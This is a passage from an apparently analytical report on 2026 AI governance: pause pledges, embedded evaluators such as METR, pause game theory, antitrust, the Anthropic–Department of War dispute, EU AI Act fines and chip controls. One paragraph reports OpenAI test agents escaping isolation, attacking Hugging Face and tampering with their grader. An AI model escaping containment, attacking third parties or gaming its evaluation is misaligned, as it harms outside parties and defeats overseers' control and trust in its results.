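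| Anthropic, 2026: pause only with a significant lead | Mainly Anthropic, which judges its own lead | Little, while the lead is open to dispute | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2025: announce any relaxation and stay safer than the rival | Its staff, or outsiders able to test both systems | Criticism | OpenAI |

None of these promises came with a deposit or a contract that an outsider could enforce. Their strength depended on how staff, customers and the public would react if a company broke them, which is uncertain for the reasons that critics of audience costs have given.

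### Pauses and promises after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company responded by pausing the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and by putting its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models.

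These pauses were sunk costs, which makes them better evidence of caution than a policy document. But OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents, and any company would have had reasons to stop then, including the risk of lawsuits. We cannot infer from this that it would stop because a rival asked.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down. He states his goal in the words of an open letter he links to, "Pacing the Frontier". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to check this, while training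 continues.

His plan has three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Finally, those countries' governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but the other two depend on rivals and governments.

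Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman's promise gives some support to Amodei's belief that companies copy each other's good practices. However, he promised inspections, which are a far smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so the exchange does not test the model in which one firm's slowdown slows the others.

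According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. Coordination would add little if every company stopped when its own model looked dangerous, but a company deciding alone has reason to discount the harm it does to others. One company that doesn't stop can be enough to keep a race going if the others expect it to win.

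On 29 September Meta nevertheless joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Meta could sign without changing its mind because these measures do not require anyone to slow down. The accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it, though President Trump described it as "morally binding". Companies that want government business may still hesitate to embarrass him by ignoring it.

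### What the evaluators can do

Evaluators matter because most of the earlier promises were hard to check. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that this access roughly matched that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

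Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in two lower tiers have weaker rights. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization in that tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

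The negotiations were harder than the September promises suggested. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in, but complains that they are not providing the full access that "employee-like" implied.

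Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whose authority comes from the law. METR can report that Anthropic has broken a promise, which makes violations more likely to be detected, but it cannot punish anyone. If METR noticed 90% of violations but only 10% of those brought a serious penalty, the chance that a violation is punished (q) would be 9%. Perfect detection would raise q only to 10%, while doubling the share of detected violations that are punished would raise it to 18%.

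### What the companies had done by December

On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each announced further steps. Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, more than 100 others were to follow, and small-scale internal research continued. Anthropic would extend the delay if its safeguards were still inadequate in January.

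METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that help doubles a company's speed, the company could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it would in about 21 months without AI help. The pause would therefore leave Anthropic with less progress than it could have made, but the company would still be moving faster than it did before.

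Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can examine them. Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security work during that time, if it has judged the model safe enough for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

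The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. His criticism is fair if the wait is judged by how much it slows Anthropic. As a commitment, the wait is easy to check, since an evaluator inside the company can find out when training ended and what the model did in the next 14 days. However, Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it without breaking its word.

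OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Its leaders wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control", and asked other developers to say the same, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Nobody can check whether a developer holds that preference, so the proposal's plan for common thresholds is more useful. The plan builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. Before crossing a threshold, a developer would have to show that it could reliably monitor its models.

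One proposed measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It might help define a red line because developers can measure it, whereas they do not agree on what superintelligence is. A rival would still need someone it trusted to run the test. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman present limits as compatible with building smarter AI. The company cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards.

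| Promise or step | State by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | Begun in October with six METR staff, with some information off limits |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | Promised in September and still only a promise in mid-October; Mowshowitz later describes partial access |
| OpenAI: pause in training and testing its most capable models | Carried out in September |
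| Anthropic: delay in pre-training | Under way, until January at the earliest |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Announced as an experiment |
| Common thresholds or limits on pace | Proposals only |
| White House Accord | Signed, without legal force |

The October position on OpenAI's evaluators comes from UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Meanwhile, both companies kept releasing advanced models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Companies had therefore completed several steps they could take alone, but none that required two of them to slow down together.

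### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026 several writers on AI risk debated whether a careful company should stop even if its rivals would not. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the name SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to the view that it should, and argued against it in a post called "Against SURA". He was responding to people who think that companies and countries worried about AI should stop whatever others do, and that worried employees should resign even if they work on safety.

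Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He believes much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, in which careful companies stay ahead and make their systems safe without a global pause. He argues that Plan C is less likely to work if those companies stop and their best people leave. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, summarizes this argument and thinks its strongest point is that people should prepare for both outcomes. But he disagrees with Alexander's conclusion, arguing that a few resignations may do little harm to Plan C while making the public and politicians take the danger more seriously. He also denies that most people in the debate want to rely on unilateral stopping alone.

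How much they disagree depends on how safe Plan C is. Suppose the world has a 95% chance of surviving after a global pause and a 75% chance under Plan C, and that campaigning for unilateral stops raises the chance of a pause from 10% to 20%. Without the campaign, the overall chance of survival is 77%. The campaign is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of survival under Plan C by less than 2.5 percentage points. If that chance were only 30%, the campaign could lower it by up to 8 points and still be worthwhile.

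Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would succeed more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who argued with him, thinks it is wild to expect one side to find a solution with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz is unsure, but sees several ways the chance of disaster could exceed 90%. Alexander also doubts that unilateral stops would make a global pause more likely. If they wouldn't, the campaign would have only downsides.

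In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind Plan C. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everybody acted the same way. Under Plan C, the good developers hurry to arrive before the bad ones. But most developers think they are the good ones, and a Chinese company could use the same argument about its American rivals, so everyone would race if they all followed this reasoning.

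As Buterin describes it, Plan C also includes a pause. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies would stop together, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before others catch up. They would have to keep this promise when breaking it would be most profitable. Well before that point, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 pledge to pause. Plan C therefore needs commitments that companies have not yet made, whether or not Alexander is right about SURA.

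### A pause that ends if rivals do not follow

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that a developer should pause first and resume if its rivals did not follow, rather than stop permanently on its own or wait for everyone to agree. He also disputed that a conditional pause is simply easier to obtain than a unilateral one.

The basic game shows why it matters how a pause ends. Suppose that each month, each developer gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. One developer pauses, and the other has to decide whether to pause too for the next year. If the first developer would end its pause after two months unless the other joined, a refusal would lead both to race for the remaining ten months.

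| First developer's choice | Rival follows at once: each gets | Rival keeps racing: rival gets | Rival keeps racing: first developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for the whole year regardless | 36 | 48 | 0 |
| Pause, but resume after two months | 36 | 18 | 10 |
| Never pause | Does not arise | 12 | 12 |

If one developer pauses for the whole year regardless of what its rival does, the rival does better by racing. If the pause will end after two months unless the rival joins, the rival does better by joining, because racing would bring it only a short advantage before both return to the worse outcome. The conditional pause is also less risky for the developer that goes first. That developer loses 2 if the rival ignores it and gains 24 if the rival joins, so pausing is worthwhile if the chance of success exceeds about 8%. For the year-long pause, the chance would have to exceed 33%.

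The calculation assumes that each developer can see what the other is doing, and that two months are too short to decide the race. A rival that expected an additional prize worth more than 18 from those two months would keep going. The first developer must also want to resume if nobody follows. Employees who joined the pause because they consider further work intolerably dangerous might refuse to resume, and if rivals expect this, they can treat the pause as permanent.

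A mutual pause in which nobody moves first avoids even the small initial loss, but it requires more people to agree on more things. In June 2026 Anthropic favoured stopping only if several well-resourced developers "in multiple countries, agree to stop under the same conditions", as Fortune (2026) quoted from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The developers would also have to agree on what starts and ends the pause and who oversees it. If four rivals were each 80% likely to accept, independently, the chance that all four would accept would be 41%. Anthropic conceded that one company could pause more easily alone, but thought this would mostly hand the lead to someone else, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

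Events in 2026 support Irving on this point. OpenAI paused some of its work twice and Anthropic delayed a training run, while nobody obtained a mutual pause. These halts show that limited unilateral pauses are possible, but they were short and partial, and they are not examples of Irving's proposal because neither company offered to extend its halt if a rival also halted. Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's September pause, but Amodei attributed it to Anthropic's own safety standards, so we cannot count it as a response to OpenAI's pause.

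Conditional pauses are easier to promise, because a chief executive who says he would stop if everyone else did gives up nothing unless they do. Demis Hassabis has said he thinks he would support such a pause. But Shapira reports that Sébastien Krier, who works on frontier policy at Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind, answered a post in favour of a coordinated slowdown with a meme of someone pointing a rifle at a Pause AI supporter. A joke is poor evidence of company policy, but this one illustrates how little outsiders can learn about what a company would do from its chief executive's remarks.

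Amodei's position is uncertain too. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would still oppose an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it. If he would, Anthropic might not stop even if its June conditions were met.

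People often confuse a unilateral pause with a mutual one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander imagines a supporter who proposes that the United States and China both pause training, while people continue to use existing systems. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead during an American pause. The relevant worry about a mutual pause is that China might refuse or secretly cheat, which is a question of assurance and inspection.

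OpenAI has a different objection to unilateral pauses. In June it argued that no single laboratory or company should determine the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should make the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Three months later it paused its own most capable models anyway. Its objection applies more strongly to a company that tries to set the pace for the whole industry than to one that slows only itself.

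### Antitrust limits on mutual pledges

American law treats a company that slows down on its own very differently from companies that agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain restrictions on output, as illegal "per se", regardless of any benefits, and judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm to it.

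A court could see a joint promise to develop AI more slowly as a restriction on output. If it did, the companies' concern for safety would probably not save the agreement. Even under the rule of reason, safety may count for less than one would expect, because the court considers effects on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, rejecting their argument that competition was too dangerous because lower prices would lead to unsafe structures.

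Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by agreeing on less. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. Joint funding is much easier to defend, but it doesn't include the restraint that would end a race. An agreement that no company will cross a capability threshold without passing certain safety tests falls somewhere in between. Existing law, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives joint research only partial protection.

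Antitrust law therefore weakens mutual pledges in two ways. No American court would enforce an illegal agreement, so a company could not sue a rival for breaking it. Companies that kept the agreement might also have to pay damages. In the basic game, if developers expected to lose 0.5 in antitrust cases for holding back by agreement, the reward needed to make them hold back would rise from just over 1 to just over 1.5.

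Amodei acknowledges the problem and suggests that governments mediate or waive the antitrust rules. Congress could also create an exemption, or require every developer to observe the same waiting period, so that the companies would not need an agreement. Embedded evaluators are less of a problem because each company can admit them on its own.

Irving's proposal has some advantage here because companies may lawfully respond to their rivals' actions if they have not agreed with each other to do so. A second developer could therefore decide for itself to pause after the first. But the offer would need careful wording. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only major rival to stop a price war. A developer that publicly promised to stay paused for as long as its rivals did might face the same accusation.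 Announcing a pause of fixed length and deciding afterwards whether to extend it would be safer, but rivals would know less about what they could gain by following.

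## Governments threatening AI companies under their own law

Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to restrain one another, but a government can pressure any company in its territory through contracts, licences and fines. In 2026 the US government twice threatened Anthropic in this way at short notice. The European Union relied instead on penalties it had written into law in 2024, which a developer can read before it decides how fast to go.

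### The Department of War's ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

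At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The designation would have punished Anthropic for refusing. Using the Act would have been closer to brute force, since the government would have taken what Anthropic would not give. The two measures were also hard to justify together, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

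Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a phase-out of up to six months. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military.

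Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under both statutes |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California blocks Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the first designation |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the second designation |
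| 3 June | The department reaffirms its decision |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government asks the full court to refuse |

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Washington case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force.

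### Two accounts of the same dispute

The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might limit its operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had wanted a role in approving military decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for any exception to the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Thayer (2026) defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier the military relies on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

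Anthropic replied that its limits existed only in the contract. It said it could not see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future model before delivery.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She relied partly on the wording of Trump's and Hegseth's posts and partly on the department's thin justification, a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after both posts. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. The first statute also requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system,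 and Lin found no sign that Anthropic was an adversary.

The appeals court applied a statute that covers tampering by "any person". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority needed only to find Hegseth's decision reasonable and did not require a hostile motive. The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had discussed a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and noted that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought this statute, too, required malice.

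The judges also disagreed about motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation and that the company's public advocacy had played no part in it.

The military's need for a dependable supplier is a good reason to end a contract, and Lin agreed that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked. But that need does not explain why a contractor should lose the right to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. The threat was so large because of this wider ban. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that all the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

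### Whether giving in would have helped

Even under that threat, Anthropic kept its last two limits. The company said that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it, so it may have valued the limits more than the revenue. It may also have expected the courts to lift some of the penalty, which would have lowered q, the chance of suffering it.

The two rulings imply different values for q′, the chance of suffering the penalty after complying. The government told Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms on 27 February. If so, q′ was as high as q, and no penalty could have given Anthropic a reason to accept. But if Anthropic's refusal of a contract term prompted the designation, as the appeals court found, accepting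 the term would probably have prevented it. The government's lawyers made their argument months after the ultimatum, so it is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done at the time.

The government also found its punishment awkward to maintain. It needed Claude for up to six more months, and in April White House officials were talking with Amodei about how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. By then, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model.

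### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic responded much faster to Lutnick's letter of 12 June, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed offline for about 18 days. It closed the models to everyone, which was more than he had asked, probably because it would otherwise have had to establish every user's nationality within 90 minutes.

Anthropic could tell what to do only after the letter arrived. The restrictions had no stated basis, so neither Anthropic nor its rivals could tell which feature of the models, or which act by the company, had prompted them. It was up to the government whether to grant a licence or lift the restrictions.

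| Question | Department of War, February | Commerce Department, June |
|---|---|---|
| What did the sender demand? | Permission for all lawful uses of Claude | No access for foreign nationals without a licence |
| Of whom? | Anthropic, although a January memorandum required the same term in all the department's AI contracts | Anthropic |
| By when? | Three days | 90 minutes |
| Under what penalty? | Designation and loss of government and contractor business, or compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Criminal and civil penalties |
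| What would end the pressure? | Acceptance of the term, in theory | A licence or a change of mind by the government |
| Did the target believe the threat? | Probably, but it refused anyway | It seems so |
| Did conduct change? | Anthropic had already dropped most limits, but it kept the last two | Yes, within hours |

Both threats were compellent, severe and sudden, so these features cannot explain why only the June threat succeeded. The demands differed more. In February the government wanted lasting permission for uses that Anthropic considered dangerous. The June shutdown cost Anthropic money, but the company could reverse it later and didn't have to do anything it thought wrong.

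### Penalties that companies can read in advance

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year, or €15 million if that is more. This power took effect in August 2026. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Under the Act, these penalties enforce a list of duties. Providers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce the largest risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer may still dispute how much testing is enough, but it knows which subjects the duties cover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that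 it has no further grounds for action. A company that complies therefore has an assurance that the companies in both American cases lacked.

Whether the fine deters a company depends on how much the company gains by skipping the required safety work. Suppose a developer had a turnover of $20 billion last year, and releasing a model early without that work earns it an extra $50 million in profit per week. The largest possible fine would be $600 million, or twelve weeks of that extra profit.

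| Assumed chance of the full fine | Expected fine | Head start worth the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 million | 4 days |
| 20% | $120 million | 17 days |
| 50% | $300 million | 6 weeks |
| 100% | $600 million | 12 weeks |

If the safety work takes four weeks, the developer gains $200 million by skipping it, so the fine is a deterrent only if the chance of paying exceeds 33%. For a delay of six weeks, the length of Anthropic's announced minimum in November, the chance would have to exceed 50%. No fine under this rule would deter a developer that gained more than twelve weeks by cheating.

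Fast growth weakens the penalty, because the Commission bases the maximum fine on the preceding year's turnover. If the developer's revenue had tripled to $20 billion since then, the largest fine would be $200 million, or four weeks' gain. A conglomerate with a turnover of $400 billion could owe $12 billion, so a less than 2% chance of that fine would deter it from seeking the same $200 million gain. The rule is therefore much harsher on a company for which AI is a sideline than on one that mainly does AI.

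A market restriction could make up the difference. Suppose the Commission also kept the model out of Europe for 20 weeks, costing the developer $40 million per week. The total penalty would rise from $600 million to $1.4 billion. At a 20% chance of being penalized, the developer would expect to lose $280 million, enough to deter it from taking the four-week head start. But European customers would lose the model too, so the Commission might hesitate to impose a restriction even where it would readily impose a fine.

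California's SB 53, passed in 2025, limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation. The developer in the example would earn that much in about three and a half hours, so such a law has to rely mainly on publicity and required disclosures.

Illinois's SB 315 includes audits, which make violations easier to detect. If regulators noticed 30% of violations without audits and 80% with them, and fully punished 40% of those they noticed, audits would raise the chance of punishment from 12% to 32%. With a $600 million penalty, the expected loss would rise from $72 million to $192 million, still slightly less than the $200 million gained from a four-week head start. If the penalty were $1 million, even perfect audits would achieve little unless customers or courts reacted to the findings.

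The June shutdown may have cost as much as a large fine. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earned half the revenue of a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 18 days offline would have cost it about $490 million in sales. The half share is an assumption, and some customers would have used older models instead, which would have reduced the loss. Still, a company could lose nearly as much as the largest EU fine without anyone having found that it broke a rule.

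### What companies learn from sudden threats

A government that carries out one threat makes its next one more believable. The US government showed in February that it would punish a supplier whose product it still used, and in June that it could take a model off the market within a day. If it enforced a safety law with the same determination, developers would have good reason to expect punishment for breaking it.

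The appeals court's ruling also makes an improvised measure more like a standing rule. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Anthropic made a similar point in its request for a rehearing, warning that companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A developer that writes limits into its next military contract can therefore foresee this risk better than Anthropic could.

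A developer that expects the government to punish caution has less reason to follow a safety rule. The developer in the earlier example faces a 20% chance of a $600 million fine for racing, an expected loss of $120 million. Suppose the government may also impose a sudden $500 million penalty, with a 15% chance if the developer insists on limits and a 5% chance if it does not. Caution then has an extra expected cost of $50 million, which reduces the developer's net incentive to hold back to $70 million. The fine would deter racing for a head start of up to 10 days, instead of 17. If the sudden penalty were equally likely in both cases, the fine would deter as much as before.

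The February dispute resembles the first case, because Anthropic's limits led to the ultimatum. The June letter is harder to classify, since nobody outside the government knew what had prompted it. If developers concluded that Lutnick had singled out the most capable models, they might release such models more slowly or be less willing to describe what they can do. Slower releases would help a government that wanted restraint, but less disclosure would make its inspectors' work harder.

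Haste also makes a threat easier to defeat in court. The department's rules required a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael supplied it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Lin counted this against the department, but the appeals court excused a failure to follow the second statute's procedures as harmless. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everybody who uses Anthropic's models. Still, because one judge blocked the widest sanctions within a month, the next company may take a similar threat less seriously than a fine with an established procedure.

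There is little evidence that rival developers changed how they build AI because of either episode. The clearest reaction came from OpenAI. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, it announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memorandum, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". OpenAI may have wanted the contract anyway, and Hegseth had already told every supplier in a January memorandum which term to expect, so the timing does not show that the threat made OpenAI less cautious. But OpenAI's readiness to take the business meant the government had less to lose by punishing Anthropic.

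More than 100 companies contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Lin thought the government had meant to make an example of Anthropic for other AI companies and defence contractors. If this worked, developers would refrain from asking for some limits in later contracts, and court records would not show it.

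## Chip controls and pressure between the United States and China

A government has less power over foreign developers than over domestic ones, and the United States has tried to slow Chinese developers mostly by controlling exports. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. When it tightened the rules in November 2026, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called them "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Most of the controls are not coercion as this report uses the word, because they contain no demand that China could meet.

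### Denial without a demand

American chip controls slow Chinese developers by denying them chips, whatever the developers or their government decide. The controls are therefore closer to brute force than to a threat, which works by changing the target's decisions. To compel China, the United States would have to make a demand and promise to lift the controls once China met it. The controls could also have worked as a deterrent if Chinese developers had given up because they expected to fail without American chips, but they kept going.

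The United States introduced the 2022 controls to keep China from getting processors that could support advanced AI and military uses, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Chinese companies got around the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which was easier than importing the chips. The rule of November 2026 restricts this. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's aim of stopping "certain foreign actors" from using such power to threaten American security. That aim does not specify what China could do to have the rule lifted.

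The rule contains a threat against other countries. Most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Malaysia can lower its risk of these penalties by policing its data centres, but the word "tolerate" doesn't make clear how much policing would be enough.

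### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Officials had justified the control on national security grounds, but in July the administration let sales resume, and Lutnick said this was part of the deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

The H200 is much more powerful, though still two generations behind Nvidia's best. In December 2025 Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to Financial Express, shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, buyers had to follow screening procedures, and the chips were subject to a 25% tariff. None of these conditions concerned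 how a buyer developed AI.

The department did not apply its conditions very strictly. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, pressed staff to speed up approvals. The New York Times found that the listed address of one approved buyer was an empty building, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. On 17 November 2026, the day after the department released its new rule, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but gave no reason. Less than a week later, Trump helped reinstate Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who had argued hardest for selling to China.

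Reversals like these matter less when the United States simply denies China chips, because the shortage constrains China whether or not it was expected. They matter a great deal if the United States wants something in return for chips. In the basic game, a reward works if (r − r′)R exceeds 1, where R is the reward's value to China, r is the chance of receiving it after holding back, and r′ is the chance of receiving it after racing. Suppose R is 4, r is 0.7 and r′ is 0.2. Then (r − r′)R is 2, and the offer works. After several reversals, China might think that a later decision could cancel the sales even if it held back, and that lobbying could secure them even if it raced. If r falls to 0.5 and r′ rises to 0.4, (r − r′)R drops to 0.4 and the offer fails.

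Chinese behaviour is consistent with this. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions inside the administration, which gives them a reason to cultivate Trump. A government that hopes to win relief through the president's goodwill has little reason to offer restraint in exchange.

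### Rare earths and the truce

China's own export controls are easier to recognize as coercion. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, in retaliation for wider American chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements, and in October it extended the licensing rules. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Later that month he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, under which each side suspended some of its measures.

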